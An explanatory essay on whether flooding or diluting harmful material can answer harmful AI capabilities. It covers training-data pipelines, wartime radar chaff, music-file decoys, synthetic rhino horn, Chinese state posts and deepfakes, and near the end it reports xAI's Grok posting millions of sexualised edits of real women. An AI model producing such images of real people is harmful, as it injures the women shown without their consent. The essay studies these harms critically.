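# Saturation and dilution as responses to harmful AI capabilities

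## What do saturation and dilution mean as answers to a harmful AI capability?

An AI capability is harmful when people can use it to do damage, such as forging a video of a real person or breaking into somebody else's computers. Saturation and dilution are responses in which somebody adds material and leaves the harmful thing in place, hoping that it will then matter less. Most other responses take something away, as when a developer holds a model back, a website blocks certain uploads, or a government bans an application.

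Saturation means making a harmful product, or imitations of it, so common that it loses its effect. For example, if an embarrassing rumour about a pupil is going round a school, her friends could start twenty sillier ones, about her and everyone else, until nobody believes any of them. Dilution means adding other material so that the harmful or sensitive part becomes a smaller share of the whole, as when a cook adds water to soup that is too salty. Restriction, the usual answer, means removing, filtering, blocking, banning or withholding the harmful thing or access to it, such as by locking a medicine cabinet.

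Saturation and dilution overlap, since twenty false rumours also shrink the true one's share of the gossip. But saturation works only if the pupils grow tired or sceptical. If they don't, the friends have made twenty new problems. Dilution doesn't depend on how people react, just as diluting soup makes it less salty whatever the diners think of it.

Added material can affect what people believe, as the rumours do, or what an observer can infer. For example, a family going away for a fortnight might put a lamp on a timer. The lit window is a decoy, a false item that passes for a real one (a mass of decoys is called chaff). A burglar who knows about timers still can't tell which lit houses are empty, so the lamp works even when the trick is well known.

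Finally, added material can change what an AI model learns, even if nobody believes the material. Training fits a model to whatever text it receives, including text that somebody planted. Planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves is called data poisoning. Developers also add their own training material, for better purposes and with much easier access.

### Where material can enter a model

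A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. It produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most companies say little about how they set those numbers, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the finished ones.

Developers first collect text. Many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages saved by a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page. Anyone who can publish a web page therefore has some chance of getting text into the training data.

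Much crawled web text never reaches a model because developers filter it out, which is a form of restriction applied to training data. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes raw crawled text as too noisy and inconsistent to use directly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a strict pipeline that took Common Crawl pages up to October 2025, blocked known malicious addresses, and kept only pages that a classifier (a program that assigns items to categories) confidently labelled English or Chinese. The pipeline also used a second classifier to find prohibited content, removed duplicates, and used two further fine-tuned models to judge quality.

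Removing duplicates matters most for anyone relying on repetition alone. The English web data in *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, came from 99 Common Crawl snapshots. Removing near-identical documents across all of them cut the text by 80%, presumably in large part because the same pages had been captured repeatedly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that first removes exact copies, then finds likely matches with a comparison that takes little compute, and then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the two texts. If a pair is close enough, the process deletes the document that ranks lower by source and quality. It therefore reduces ten thousand copies of one page to roughly one, probably the copy on the better-regarded site.

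The next step is pretraining, the long first training on a huge body of text. The training program feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and shifts the model's numbers slightly towards the right answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model this took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 specialised chips. Developers routinely change the proportions of different material in their training data. Olmo 3's developers repeated high-quality text so that it made up more of the mix, and they followed the main run with 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge.

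Fine-tuning is the shorter training that adjusts the model after pretraining. For Olmo 3, it took about nine days. The developers trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by trial and error on scored tasks. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, later stages like these refine particular abilities, while general competence in language comes mainly from pretraining. Outsiders have less opportunity to influence fine-tuning than pretraining, because the developer picks or writes the examples.

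The last opening is retrieval, which needs no training. The system looks up web pages or documents when it answers and bases the answer on them. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 to call outside tools for this kind of information seeking. A page posted in the morning could shape an answer that afternoon, but it stops doing so once the page is gone, whereas the effect of pretraining text stays in the model's weights.

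### Share and count

Adding material can help only if the harm depends on the proportion of bad items rather than their absolute number.

If readers can't tell fake reports from true ones in a news feed, their confidence in the next item should equal the proportion of items that are true. A feed with five fakes among ten items is useless. A publisher who adds 990 true reports reduces the fakes to one in two hundred and makes the feed useful again without finding or deleting any of them.

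Forged sexual images of real people are different because each one harms the person it shows, however many others exist. Dilution, such as adding ten thousand landscapes to the same website, does not reduce that harm. Saturation with forged images of other people does not reduce it either, and it increases the total harm by creating new victims.

Dilution lowers the proportion of harmful material without reducing the total, just as adding water to soup makes each spoonful less salty but leaves the same amount of salt in the pot. A useful test for any proposal is to hold the number of harmful items fixed, imagine ten times as much harmless material around them, and ask whether anyone is better off. Sometimes the answer depends on how much time someone has. If a copied archive is mostly junk, a thief finds fewer secrets in one evening but can still find them all in a year.

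Only experiments can show whether diluting harmful text in a model's training data reduces what the model learns from it. A page of a thousand tokens is about one six-billionth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. If the page's effect depends on its share of the text, it can hardly matter, but if the effect depends on how many such pages there are, adding other text doesn't protect against it.

### Sorting

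People usually try to separate the added material from the real material, by eye, by rule or with a classifier, but the discussion so far has assumed that nobody does. Simple arithmetic shows how much of the added material's effect this filtering can undo.

Take G real items and D decoys. A sorter keeps a fraction t of the real items and a fraction f of the decoys. What remains is tG real items and fD decoys, so the real share after sorting is

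tG / (tG + fD)

Let there be 100 real items and 9,900 decoys, and let the sorter keep 95% of the real ones (t = 0.95).

| | Items left | Real share | Items to check per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| f = 0.01 | 194 | about 49% | about 2 |
| f = 0.001 | about 105 | about 91% | about 1.1 |

Finding the real items among the decoys is hopeless without a sorter. If a sorter lets through one decoy in a hundred, each item that gets through has about an even chance of being real. If it lets through only one in a thousand, very few decoys remain. In both cases, the sorter also discards five real items.

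The reason is easier to see in odds. Before sorting, the odds that an item is real are G to D. Sorting multiplies them by t/f, which is 95 in the first case and 950 in the second. To push the real share back down to 1% against the weaker sorter, the defender needs 95 times as many decoys, about 940,000. That may be fine if decoys cost nothing to make. The defender can also make better decoys. If each one becomes ten times as likely to slip through, so that f rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the real share falls to about 9%, the same as with ten times as many decoys of the old quality. If decoys get through as often as real items do, f equals t and sorting leaves the odds unchanged.

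The same formula covers training data, with the developer as the sorter. The Beam developers accept that their duplicate filter will sometimes delete documents it should have kept, which means t is below one. In return, the filter runs faster and catches more of the copies. The formula treats t and f as fixed over time, but real sorters study the decoys and improve.

### Foil over Hamburg

One unusually well-measured case comes from the Second World War. German air defence at night relied on radar, which sends out radio pulses and displays the echoes. A metal strip half as long as the radar's wavelength returns its own strong echo, so strips about 27 centimetres long would confuse both the Würzburg radars on the ground, which directed guns, searchlights and fighters, and the Lichtenstein radars aboard the fighters. The British called the strips Window. Both sides knew the principle well before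 anyone used it over Germany, but held off for fear that the enemy would copy it.

The Royal Air Force had been holding back its radar-reflecting strips, but used them on the night of 24 July 1943. According to O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, 746 bombers on their way to Hamburg released 92 million strips, which produced echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. By that estimate, about one echo in fifteen was a bomber. Searchlights wandered, and ground controllers told German pilots they could not help. The British lost 1.5% of the force, compared with 7.2% in a raid on the city a year earlier in similar weather. *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force (Vol. II)*, the New Zealand official history, gives 87 bombers lost from 3,095 sorties over the four big British raids on Hamburg, and between 40,000 and 50,000 people killed in the city.

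The effect began to fade within days. By O'Dell's account, losses on the next three raids were 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1%. The Germans had noticed that the cloud of foil hid each bomber but showed the route of the whole stream, so controllers broadcast a running commentary on the cloud's position, and fighter crews flew into it and searched by eye. In mid-August, fighters using this method inflicted losses of 7% on a raid on Peenemünde. By early 1944, most night fighters also carried a new radar, the SN-2, which used a frequency the strips did not affect.

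German engineers also learned to tell aircraft echoes from foil echoes. Foil drifts with the wind while an aircraft moves fast, and speed shifts the frequency of an echo (the Doppler effect). An attachment called Würzlaus used that shift to separate the two, and another, Nürnberg, let operators listen for the flutter that propellers put into an echo. According to the wartime timeline in *Düppel considerations*, a web page on German radar history, a test station pointed to the Doppler method in January 1943, and engineers demonstrated a Würzlaus on 10 August, just over two weeks after the first Hamburg raid. Against radars fitted with Würzlaus, the British needed roughly three times as much foil for the same effect.

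Sorting also had a drawback here. According to the American wartime magazine articles in *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, all of these attachments shortened the radar's range so much that the Allies at first thought them useless. Prisoners from Normandy reported otherwise, and practically every small Würzburg of the latest type around Cherbourg turned out to have some of them.

British losses over Germany averaged 6.3% in January 1944, above the 5% that O'Dell treats as the acceptable limit. The Germans' ability to see through the foil doesn't account for all of these losses, because by then they were also homing on the radio signals of the bombers' own navigation and warning sets. The foil still gave some protection. On the night of 24 March 1944, very strong winds scattered both the strips and the bomber stream, and radar-guided guns shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft that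 the British lost.

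## Has flooding a market or a forum with fakes worked before?

People flooded markets and forums with fakes well before generative AI made them easy to produce. In the best-measured attempt, the music industry paid in the early 2000s to fill file-sharing networks with broken copies of its own songs.

### Broken songs on KaZaA

On a file-sharing network, users copy files directly from one another's computers. The record industry first tried to restrict these networks, as Liang, Kumar and colleagues recount in *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*. Napster, an early network, kept a central index of who had which song, and American courts effectively shut it down in 2001. KaZaA spread its index over tens of thousands of users' machines, so the record companies had no single target. They sued individual users instead, which by some estimates cut illicit sharing by a fifth, and hired companies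 such as Overpeer to plant decoys. A typical decoy was the real song with tens of seconds of noise in the middle. *Content Availability, Pollution and Poisoning in File Sharing Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Christin, Weigend and Chuang, 2005) reports that some people who searched for Madonna's "American Life" got a recording of her scolding them.

In May 2004 Liang and colleagues ran a program that queried nearly all the machines holding KaZaA's index and listed the copies of seven current hits. They counted a copy as unusable if software couldn't decode it, or if its length differed from the CD's by more than 10%. To check this rule, they listened to all 651 versions of two songs that had passed it, and found that 7% to 8% of those were bad too. The true shares are therefore a little higher than these:

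| Song | Copies found | Unusable, all copies | Unusable, copies that users rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My Band" | 1,816,663 | 77% | 52% |
| "Naughty Girl" | 631,387 | 69% | 49% |
| "Tipsy" | 853,688 | 61% | 17% |
| "Toxic" | 650,529 | 52% | 2% |
| "Where Is the Love?" | 448,987 | 38% | 4% |
| "Hey Ya" | 734,108 | 37% | 21% |
| "Ocean Avenue" | 174,106 | 19% | 7% |

Five older hits, including "Hey Jude", had far fewer copies and much lower levels of damage, under 2% for three of them. Copying accidents therefore can't explain the figures for the new songs.

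Decoys made up a very large share of the copies, but a listener needed only one good copy and could recognise it by playing it. Someone who picked copies of "My Band" at random would have had about a 73% chance of getting a good one within five downloads. The decoys wasted people's time and tried their patience, but people could still get the song.

KaZaA also let users rate files, which should have helped others avoid the decoys. The main problem was that fewer than 2% of copies had any rating. In Liang and colleagues' data, copies rated good were unusable less often than copies in general for every song, and the gap was very large for "Toxic". They still judged the ratings useless, partly because they suspected the decoy companies of rating their own files as good. They also suspected that many people left downloads in their shared folders without listening to them, and so passed the decoys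 on. Over 19 days, the share of unusable copies barely changed for the two songs they tracked.

Christin and colleagues tested sorting files by number of copies, which needs no ratings. They searched four networks for songs, films and software that nobody seemed to be attacking, though accidentally broken files were common on some of the networks. For one song, they tried to download the 30 results with the most copies. On KaZaA's network, a good copy arrived within 20 minutes, because people spread good files but rarely spread ones they have noticed are broken.

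They then added simulated decoys to their measurements. If every decoy was different, real copies stayed at the top of the ranking until the decoys pushed them off the end of the results list. For an item with 100 real results, that would take about 9,900 decoys, possibly at every machine that held part of the index. When users sorted by popularity, copying the decoys to make them look popular took far fewer files. Thirty or forty decoys with about ten copies each, or 300 to 400 files at each of those machines, could take over the top of the ranking. A website that listed known fakes could counter this, but an attacker could get round the list by replacing the decoys often.

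Neither team measured whether the fakes made people give up and buy the CD, which was what the record companies were paying for. Liang and colleagues still described file sharing as rampant. Christin and colleagues also pointed out that a record company had little reason to wreck a whole network, since that would protect its competitors' music for free. So each flood of fakes targeted particular titles, presumably for the months when those titles were selling.

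### Synthetic rhino horn

The rhino horn market should be harder to flood with fakes than the music market, because buyers pay a lot and have good reason to check. The main markets are China and Vietnam, where some buyers carve the horn and others swallow it as a medicine, which doesn't work. International trade in it is illegal, but the number of rhinos poached in South Africa still rose from 83 in 2008 to 1,215 in 2014, according to Wake Forest University's *Synthetic horns may save rhinos*.

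Pembient, an American biotech company that emerged in 2015, planned to make rhino horn in a laboratory and sell it cheaply. Its chief executive, Matthew Markus, told the radio reporters Kim and Woods (2024), in *How one tech startup aims to disrupt the market*, that he wanted the product to "invade the illicit market and collapse it".

Synthetic horn that is as good as the real thing would make poaching less profitable by increasing supply and lowering the price. Synthetic horn that is worse but looks the same would do so by making buyers doubt that a horn is real. Suppose a buyer would pay $20,000 for a real horn and nothing for a fake, and can't tell them apart. When half the horns on sale are fake, any one horn is worth at most $10,000 to him, and a poacher who needs $12,000 to make the risk worthwhile stops hunting. Economists call this adverse selection, and their usual example is the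 used car whose faults only the seller knows.

The economist Fred Chen has argued for the second product, horn that buyers can't distinguish from wild horn but wouldn't want. Finding a producer is difficult because a company that sells horn wants demand and prices to stay high. It would rather make a perfect copy, and without competitors it would also limit how much it sold. In *The Economics of Synthetic Rhino Horns* (2017), Chen writes that the effect on poaching depends on how competitive the producers are and how well their horn substitutes for the wild kind. Chen suggested subsidies, more competition, or non-profit producers willing to lose money.

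Conservation groups object that legal synthetic rhino horn would also let sellers pass off real horn as synthetic. Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes (2021) modeled this risk in *Theoretical analysis of a simple permit system for selling synthetic wildlife goods*. They assumed that nobody, including the police, can tell the two apart, that buyers value them equally, and that any seller, including a poacher, can buy a sales permit for the same fee. They call the last assumption highly unrealistic, but chose it to model the worst case for rhinos.

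A poacher in this model compares two ways of selling. Let p be the price of horn, γ the permit fee, μ the chance of getting caught without a permit, and φ the penalty. The poacher expects to receive

with a permit: p − γ

without a permit: (1 − μ)p − μφ

A permit is the better choice for a poacher when p is above γ/μ − φ. Synthetic horn makes poaching less profitable by lowering the price of horn. But if permits are cheap enough for poachers to want them, it also lets them launder poached horn by selling it openly without fear of arrest. The outcome depends largely on how buyers respond to price. If they want about the same amount of horn whatever it costs, extra supply lowers the price steeply and poaching tends to fall. If a small discount attracts many new buyers, the price hardly moves and the laundering effect is more likely to outweigh the price effect.

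For China, Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes assumed that a 10% price cut raises purchases by about 5%, that poachers face a 20% chance of arrest and a $25,000 penalty, and that laboratories can supply up to 1,000 kg of synthetic horn at a cost of $500 a kilogram. In their model, synthetic horn lowers the price from $26,000 a kilogram to between about $18,000 and $22,000, and reduces poaching from 3,340 kg to between 1,904 and 2,249 kg, depending on the permit fee. Poaching falls even when the fee is low enough for poachers to buy permits. Buyers end up with more horn in total, but 1,000 kg of it is synthetic.

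Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes offer these numbers only as an illustration, and the results depend heavily on the assumption about demand. Estimates of how buyers respond to price come from an illegal market, and legal horn might attract people who now stay away. Michael Knight, who chaired the African rhino group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, warned in the news service Inside Science that cheap horn could spread horn use to people who can't currently afford it, and so widen the market for real horn later. In the model, such new demand weakens the price effect.

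The evidence from ivory is mixed. In 2008 China and Japan legally bought African elephant ivory in a one-off sale, and Kim and Woods cite research from Princeton and Berkeley suggesting that ivory poaching rose by 66%. Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes cite other research indicating that mammoth ivory imports into China helped reduce both the price of elephant ivory and elephant poaching. Mammoth ivory is the closer comparison with synthetic horn, because it is a substitute for the poached product, whereas the 2008 sale supplied more elephant ivory.

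Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes's model also omits the case in which buyers can pay to tell real horn from synthetic, or sellers can build a reputation for supplying the real thing, which they left for later work. That case seems likely at the top of the market. Kim and Woods describe interviews in which one researcher found buyers who had spent more than $40,000 on horn, and people who spend that much can afford a dealer they trust. Cheap fakes might then take over the lower end of the market and leave the expensive end largely unchanged.

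Nobody has found out, because Pembient never sold any horn. Washington state investigated the company in 2018 and brought no charges, but Markus said the investigation drove away investors. A team that included Fritz Vollrath of Oxford later made imitation horn from horsehair. In a statement reprinted in Reader Supported News' *Fake Rhino Horns Were Supposed to Foil Poachers. What Went Wrong?*, Vollrath said the team would leave it to others to develop the technique and "confuse the trade".

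### Cheerful posts in China

The Chinese government has actually carried out a flood of fakes, and on a far larger scale. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, estimated that it fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year and presents them as the opinions of ordinary people. They used leaked emails to identify 43,797 fabricated posts and the accounts behind them, then looked for similar accounts across the country. Most of the writers are government employees, and there is no evidence that they are paid extra for the posts, according to Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract* (2017).

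King and colleagues found that these writers avoid arguments and controversial subjects altogether, although most journalists and activists had assumed that they argued with the government's critics. Their posts are a form of dilution, and most praise China, the heroes of the revolution or other symbols of the regime. One post, reprinted in MPR News' *Study* (2016), reads, "We all have to work harder, to rely on ourselves."

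About half of the posts go to government websites. On commercial sites they make up only one comment in 178. King thought the posts there would be quite ineffective if the government spread them evenly, but they come in coordinated bursts. By a rough calculation, if a local office saved a year's posts for ten days, they would make up about one comment in six on those days. A reader who looked at the newest few dozen comments would see several of them.

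Chinese social media users were also bad at identifying government posters. The people they accused were nearly always arguing for the government's side. Real government posters seldom argue, so users missed them and accused sincere supporters instead.

The Chinese government combines distraction with censorship. King and colleagues had found in earlier work that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that might bring people together to act. Censorship alone seems to make people angry, according to a passage of the 2017 paper that Boing Boing (2017) reprinted, so distraction lets the government control opinion with less censorship. King and colleagues established what officials post and inferred the purpose from the content. This is strong evidence about the strategy, but it doesn't show how many readers forgot a grievance because of the posts. The government's willingness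 to keep producing hundreds of millions of posts suggests that officials believe in the method, which is weaker evidence that it works.

### Cake recipes in *Inspire*

British intelligence officers once sabotaged dangerous instructions at the source instead of trying to outnumber them with fakes. Their target was the first issue of *Inspire*, an English-language online magazine by supporters of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula. The issue came out in the summer of 2010 and included an article on making a bomb at home. Officials disclosed the sabotage in June 2011, and many newspapers reported that spies had replaced the bomb instructions with a cupcake recipe.

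According to Mail & Guardian's *Britain used cupcake recipes to ruin al-Qaeda website* (2011), British officers inserted a file of cake recipes that garbled most of an al-Qaeda magazine's 67 pages. The Los Angeles Times' *British spy agents reportedly hack Al Qaeda magazine* (2011) instead relayed a report that the inserted code was a web page of recipes. Either way, readers would have opened a visibly broken document that nobody could have mistaken for the real instructions, so it acted as a temporary block rather than a decoy.

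The block lasted about two weeks, according to Edible Geography, a food blog. Officials did not publish how many people received the spoiled file, and none of the press accounts identifies an attack that the block prevented. A year later, one British official said the disclosure was "just to let them know".

The Americans also considered restriction in this case. The head of US Cyber Command wanted to block the magazine, but the CIA objected that an attack would expose sources and methods, and the magazine was left alone. A block would probably have faced the same difficulty as the recipes, because anyone with the original file could send it out again, and a would-be bomber needs only one good copy.

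### When flooding worked

Flooding plausibly had some effect on KaZaA and in China, partly because people online see only a small part of what is there. A KaZaA user saw perhaps thirty results on a screen, and a reader of comments sees the latest ones. The flooder had to fill only that space at the right moment, which takes far fewer fakes than outnumbering everything on the network. People also had little reason to check what they saw. They don't consult an expert about a free song or a stranger's patriotic remark, though they might well do so before spending $40,000 on a horn.

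Flooding also worked better when its effect didn't need to last. Decoys are useful to a record company while a song is selling, and cheerful posts are useful to a government while people are angry about a particular issue. The foil over Hamburg was most effective in the first few nights. The fortnight's delay to *Inspire* was less of a success because bomb instructions stay usable for much longer than that.

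Someone must also pay for the fakes without expecting to earn money from them. Record companies and the Chinese government could do that because they were protecting something else. Pembient needed sales, but Chen thought the fake horn that would help rhinos most was the kind no customer would want.

The last condition is that the flood doesn't have to stop everyone. A record company gains if one downloader in ten gives up, and a government gains if most readers move on to another subject. Flooding can do that because it mainly discourages people who weren't trying very hard. It does much less against someone willing to download a fifth copy of a song after four fakes, and both the record companies and the Chinese government kept restriction in place alongside it.

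## Would a glut of deepfakes make real leaks and sexual fakes less harmful?

The broken songs on KaZaA wasted people's time but didn't injure anybody. A deepfake, which is a realistic image, recording or video of a real person made or altered with AI, can seriously harm the person it shows. Even so, one argument is that some victims would be harmed less if deepfakes were everywhere.

If forged nudes are everywhere, a woman whose former boyfriend posts a real nude photo of her can say that it's AI, and people may believe her. A blackmailer who threatens to publish such a photo would frighten her less. If the glut lasted long enough, people might stop caring about sexual images of anyone they know, real or forged. Synthetic images of child sexual abuse might also replace images made by abusing children.

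### Calling a real image fake

The idea that a glut of deepfakes would make real leaks less harmful is known mainly as a warning. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gets from calling true evidence fake when fakes are common. As the public learns how convincing forgeries can be, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, and people will be more likely to doubt it. The dividend therefore grows as efforts to educate people about deepfakes succeed, a result Chesney and Citron call perverse.

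The woman with the leaked photo would also benefit from the liar's dividend, because she could claim that the photo is AI-generated. She would be lying, but about something that is nobody else's business, and most people would be glad if she got away with it. But the public can't doubt her photo and still trust every other recording. If she has recorded her former boyfriend threatening her, he can claim that the recording is AI-generated.

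Emmanuel Macron's campaign used doubt this way on purpose in the 2017 French presidential election. Russian hackers stole documents from the campaign, altered some, and published a mass of them. Macron's staff had planted false documents throughout their own systems, so readers had reason to distrust whatever came out. Chesney and Citron count this among the reasons the leak did little damage. They also mention that the hackers were easy to trace, had found nothing very scandalous, and left enough time before the vote for staff and journalists to point out the flaws, so it's hard to say how much the decoys contributed. The decoys were at least the campaign's own files, so any harm from the deception didn't fall on outsiders.

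### Does the excuse work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022, to test the excuse that a real scandal is fake. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real incident in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The experiments randomly varied how the politician appeared to respond. Some politicians said nothing. Others falsely claimed that the story was misinformation or that the video was a deepfake, and either stressed how hard it is to know what's true nowadays or blamed their opponents.

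Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much more support the politician got by crying fake than by staying silent, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists regard 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

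| Evidence and excuse | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, "nobody can know what's true" | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text, "my opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, "nobody can know what's true" | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| Video, "my opponents are behind this" | no clear gain | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, crying fake against text cut the share of participants who opposed the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%. It mostly failed against video. The one exception, in November 2022, might be due to growing awareness of deepfakes, since the share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. But these participants also came from a different pool and were recruited just after an election, when people may have been quicker to side with their own party.

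In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked participants whether they thought the politician had really said the offensive words. Of those who saw no response from the politician, 44% thought so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw the politician claim the words were fake. Earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question about belief, had found no clear effect from such claims.

They also compared crying fake with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. Crying fake earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance. People could say "I didn't do it" long before anyone could forge a video, so if a plain denial does nearly as well, the glut of fakes may add little. Schiff and colleagues mention that plain denials may themselves work better now that people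 have fakes in mind, but their experiment couldn't test this.

Calling a genuine video a deepfake worked better as an excuse in a later German experiment. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech (*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake.

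On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, politicians who lied scored 4.39 and 4.07, while the same politicians scored 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Part of the gap is presumably because apologising lowered their scores, since an apology admits the offence and no group saw a politician stay silent. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only about 0.20 points of the 1.22-point advantage came from participants thinking the video was fake.

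The participants' doubts about the video itself are more striking. They rated how far it had been technically manipulated, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. For one of the politicians, people who had just read the apology, which accepted that the video was real, gave an average rating of 4.09. The researchers had defined deepfakes for them just before asking, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be at home.

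These results are modestly encouraging for the woman with the leaked photo. Strangers may give her the benefit of the doubt, though the video results are mixed. But nobody in these experiments knew the politician personally or rebutted the politician's claim. Her former boyfriend can rebut hers by producing more photos, or messages she sent with them, and the people whose opinion matters most to her may know enough to guess the truth.

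General doubt does harm too. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, found in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults that teaching people about generative AI made news less believable to them. Doubt about a particular item does less harm. In an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to reputations, and that journalists' fact checks could reduce it. A fact check helps the person in the video without weakening the evidence against anyone else. But it can't help somebody whose photo is real, and few journalists will investigate a picture of a schoolgirl.

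### Blackmail

A blackmailer with a real photo has less power if the victim can plausibly call it fake. But forgery also lets blackmailers threaten people who have never taken such a photo. Chesney and Citron foresaw that these people might pay anyway. They may doubt they can prove the image false, or fear the proof will come too late and reach too few people.

If 50 of a school's 1,000 pupils had ever sent someone an intimate photo, a blackmailer who needed real photos would have 50 possible targets, and one who could forge them from ordinary photos would have 1,000. If blackmailers threatened every possible target, the glut of deepfakes would have to cut the harm of each threat to a twentieth to keep total harm from rising. Blackmailers with little time would threaten fewer people, but forgery and automated messages also save them time.

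Blackmail also depends on what victims expect to happen, and a frightened fifteen-year-old is unlikely to be reassured by the average result of a survey experiment. For a glut of deepfakes to protect her, she would have to believe, when the threat arrives, that her classmates won't care.

### Harm when nobody is fooled

Disbelief reduces the harm of a sexual image only to the extent that the harm comes from other people believing it. In 2018, someone circulated a forged pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in retaliation for her outspokenness. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) reports that few people believed the video was real, but that it still set off a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats.

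Drawing on several philosophers, Mahr argues that the central harm of a sexual fake is making and sharing a sexual image of someone without her consent. The fake wrongs the person in it even if it fools nobody, because its maker has shown that he can display her however he likes and has invited others to enjoy it. A forged news clip, by contrast, mainly wrongs the viewers it fools. Mahr adds that the falseness of a sexual fake makes the imbalance of power more obvious, since the maker needs only a picture of her face.

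Some who work with victims object to the word "deepfake" for similar reasons. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, argue that it sets up a contrast between real and fake that doesn't match women's experience, since the images feel very real to them. Charlotte Laws, who campaigned for laws against "revenge porn" after someone posted nude photos of her teenage daughter, told Fortune (2019) that the distress of deepfakes is just as bad.

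In the essay *I Was Deepfaked by a Classmate*, the writer says the police promised to contact her classmate at home to scare him, though she doubts they did. So the authorities knew the image was forged and who had made it. Even so, she describes her reputation as "permanently threatened by an image we never consented to".

Cases like these show that victims can suffer serious harm even when people don't believe the images. They can't show how much harm disbelief prevents, because that would require comparing victims whose images people believed with those whose images people didn't. Disbelief probably prevents some harm, since losing a job over a picture is worse if the employer thinks it's genuine. But the saturation argument works only if disbelief removes most of the harm, and Ayyub's case is strong evidence that it sometimes removes very little.

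### Would people stop caring?

A glut of deepfakes might instead reduce harm by changing attitudes, so that a nude image no longer seemed shameful. The best reason to hope for this comes from testimony published by openparliament.ca, although the witness was not arguing for saturation. The witness asked Canadian legislators why a nude image of a woman is so damaging, and traced the answer to how society treats women's sexuality. If the damage comes from an attitude, that attitude could change, and forged nudes of everybody might help to change it.

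However, forgers don't make nudes of everybody. The same witness said that 99% of pornographic deepfakes show women. Viewers who see thousands of degrading pictures of women, and hardly any of men, have little reason to stop thinking that such pictures degrade women in particular.

People can also act on an image without caring much about it or believing it. An employer with two equally good candidates might think it 90% likely that an explicit picture of one of them is fake, and still choose the other to avoid trouble. Chesney and Citron make this point about damaging search results, citing a 2009 Microsoft study in which more than 90% of employers used search results to judge candidates, and the results had a negative effect in more than 77% of cases.

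If viewers are tiring of crude fakes, that may raise demand for better ones, which forgers can supply. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* describes images of celebrities, widespread on X, edited just enough to make them more revealing. These are more convincing than AI nudes or faces pasted into pornographic videos.

### What happened when supply rose

The supply of sexual fakes rose steeply from 2023, so if a glut makes people bored with them, as some hope, some of that boredom should be visible by now. According to Indicator (2025), a news site that investigates online deception, 2023 was the year when anyone with an internet connection could make a fake nude of any woman from a single photo. Girls in at least nine countries, including Brazil, Italy and South Korea, discovered that boys at school had made such images of them.

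Two years later, people were still using the tools heavily. Ten of the leading "nudifiers", websites that turn a clothed photo into a nude, received over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, had more than twice its monthly average for the previous winter and spring. The 4% rise could mean that use is levelling off, and visits don't show how many images people made. But even if boredom has stopped use from growing, 10 million visits a month is no comfort to the people in the pictures.

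Then Elon Musk's company xAI made forging much easier. Users of his social network X can publicly ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit a photo. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that somebody who wanted a sexual fake used to have to find a suitable tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the image in private, and then publish it somewhere else. With Grok, a single public reply to a woman's own photo did all four.

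xAI introduced the editing feature in December 2025, and on 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted upwards of 4.4 million images, about fourteen times the 311,762 of the previous nine, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported from an analytics firm's data. They used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated conservatively that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. That is about 200,000 a day.

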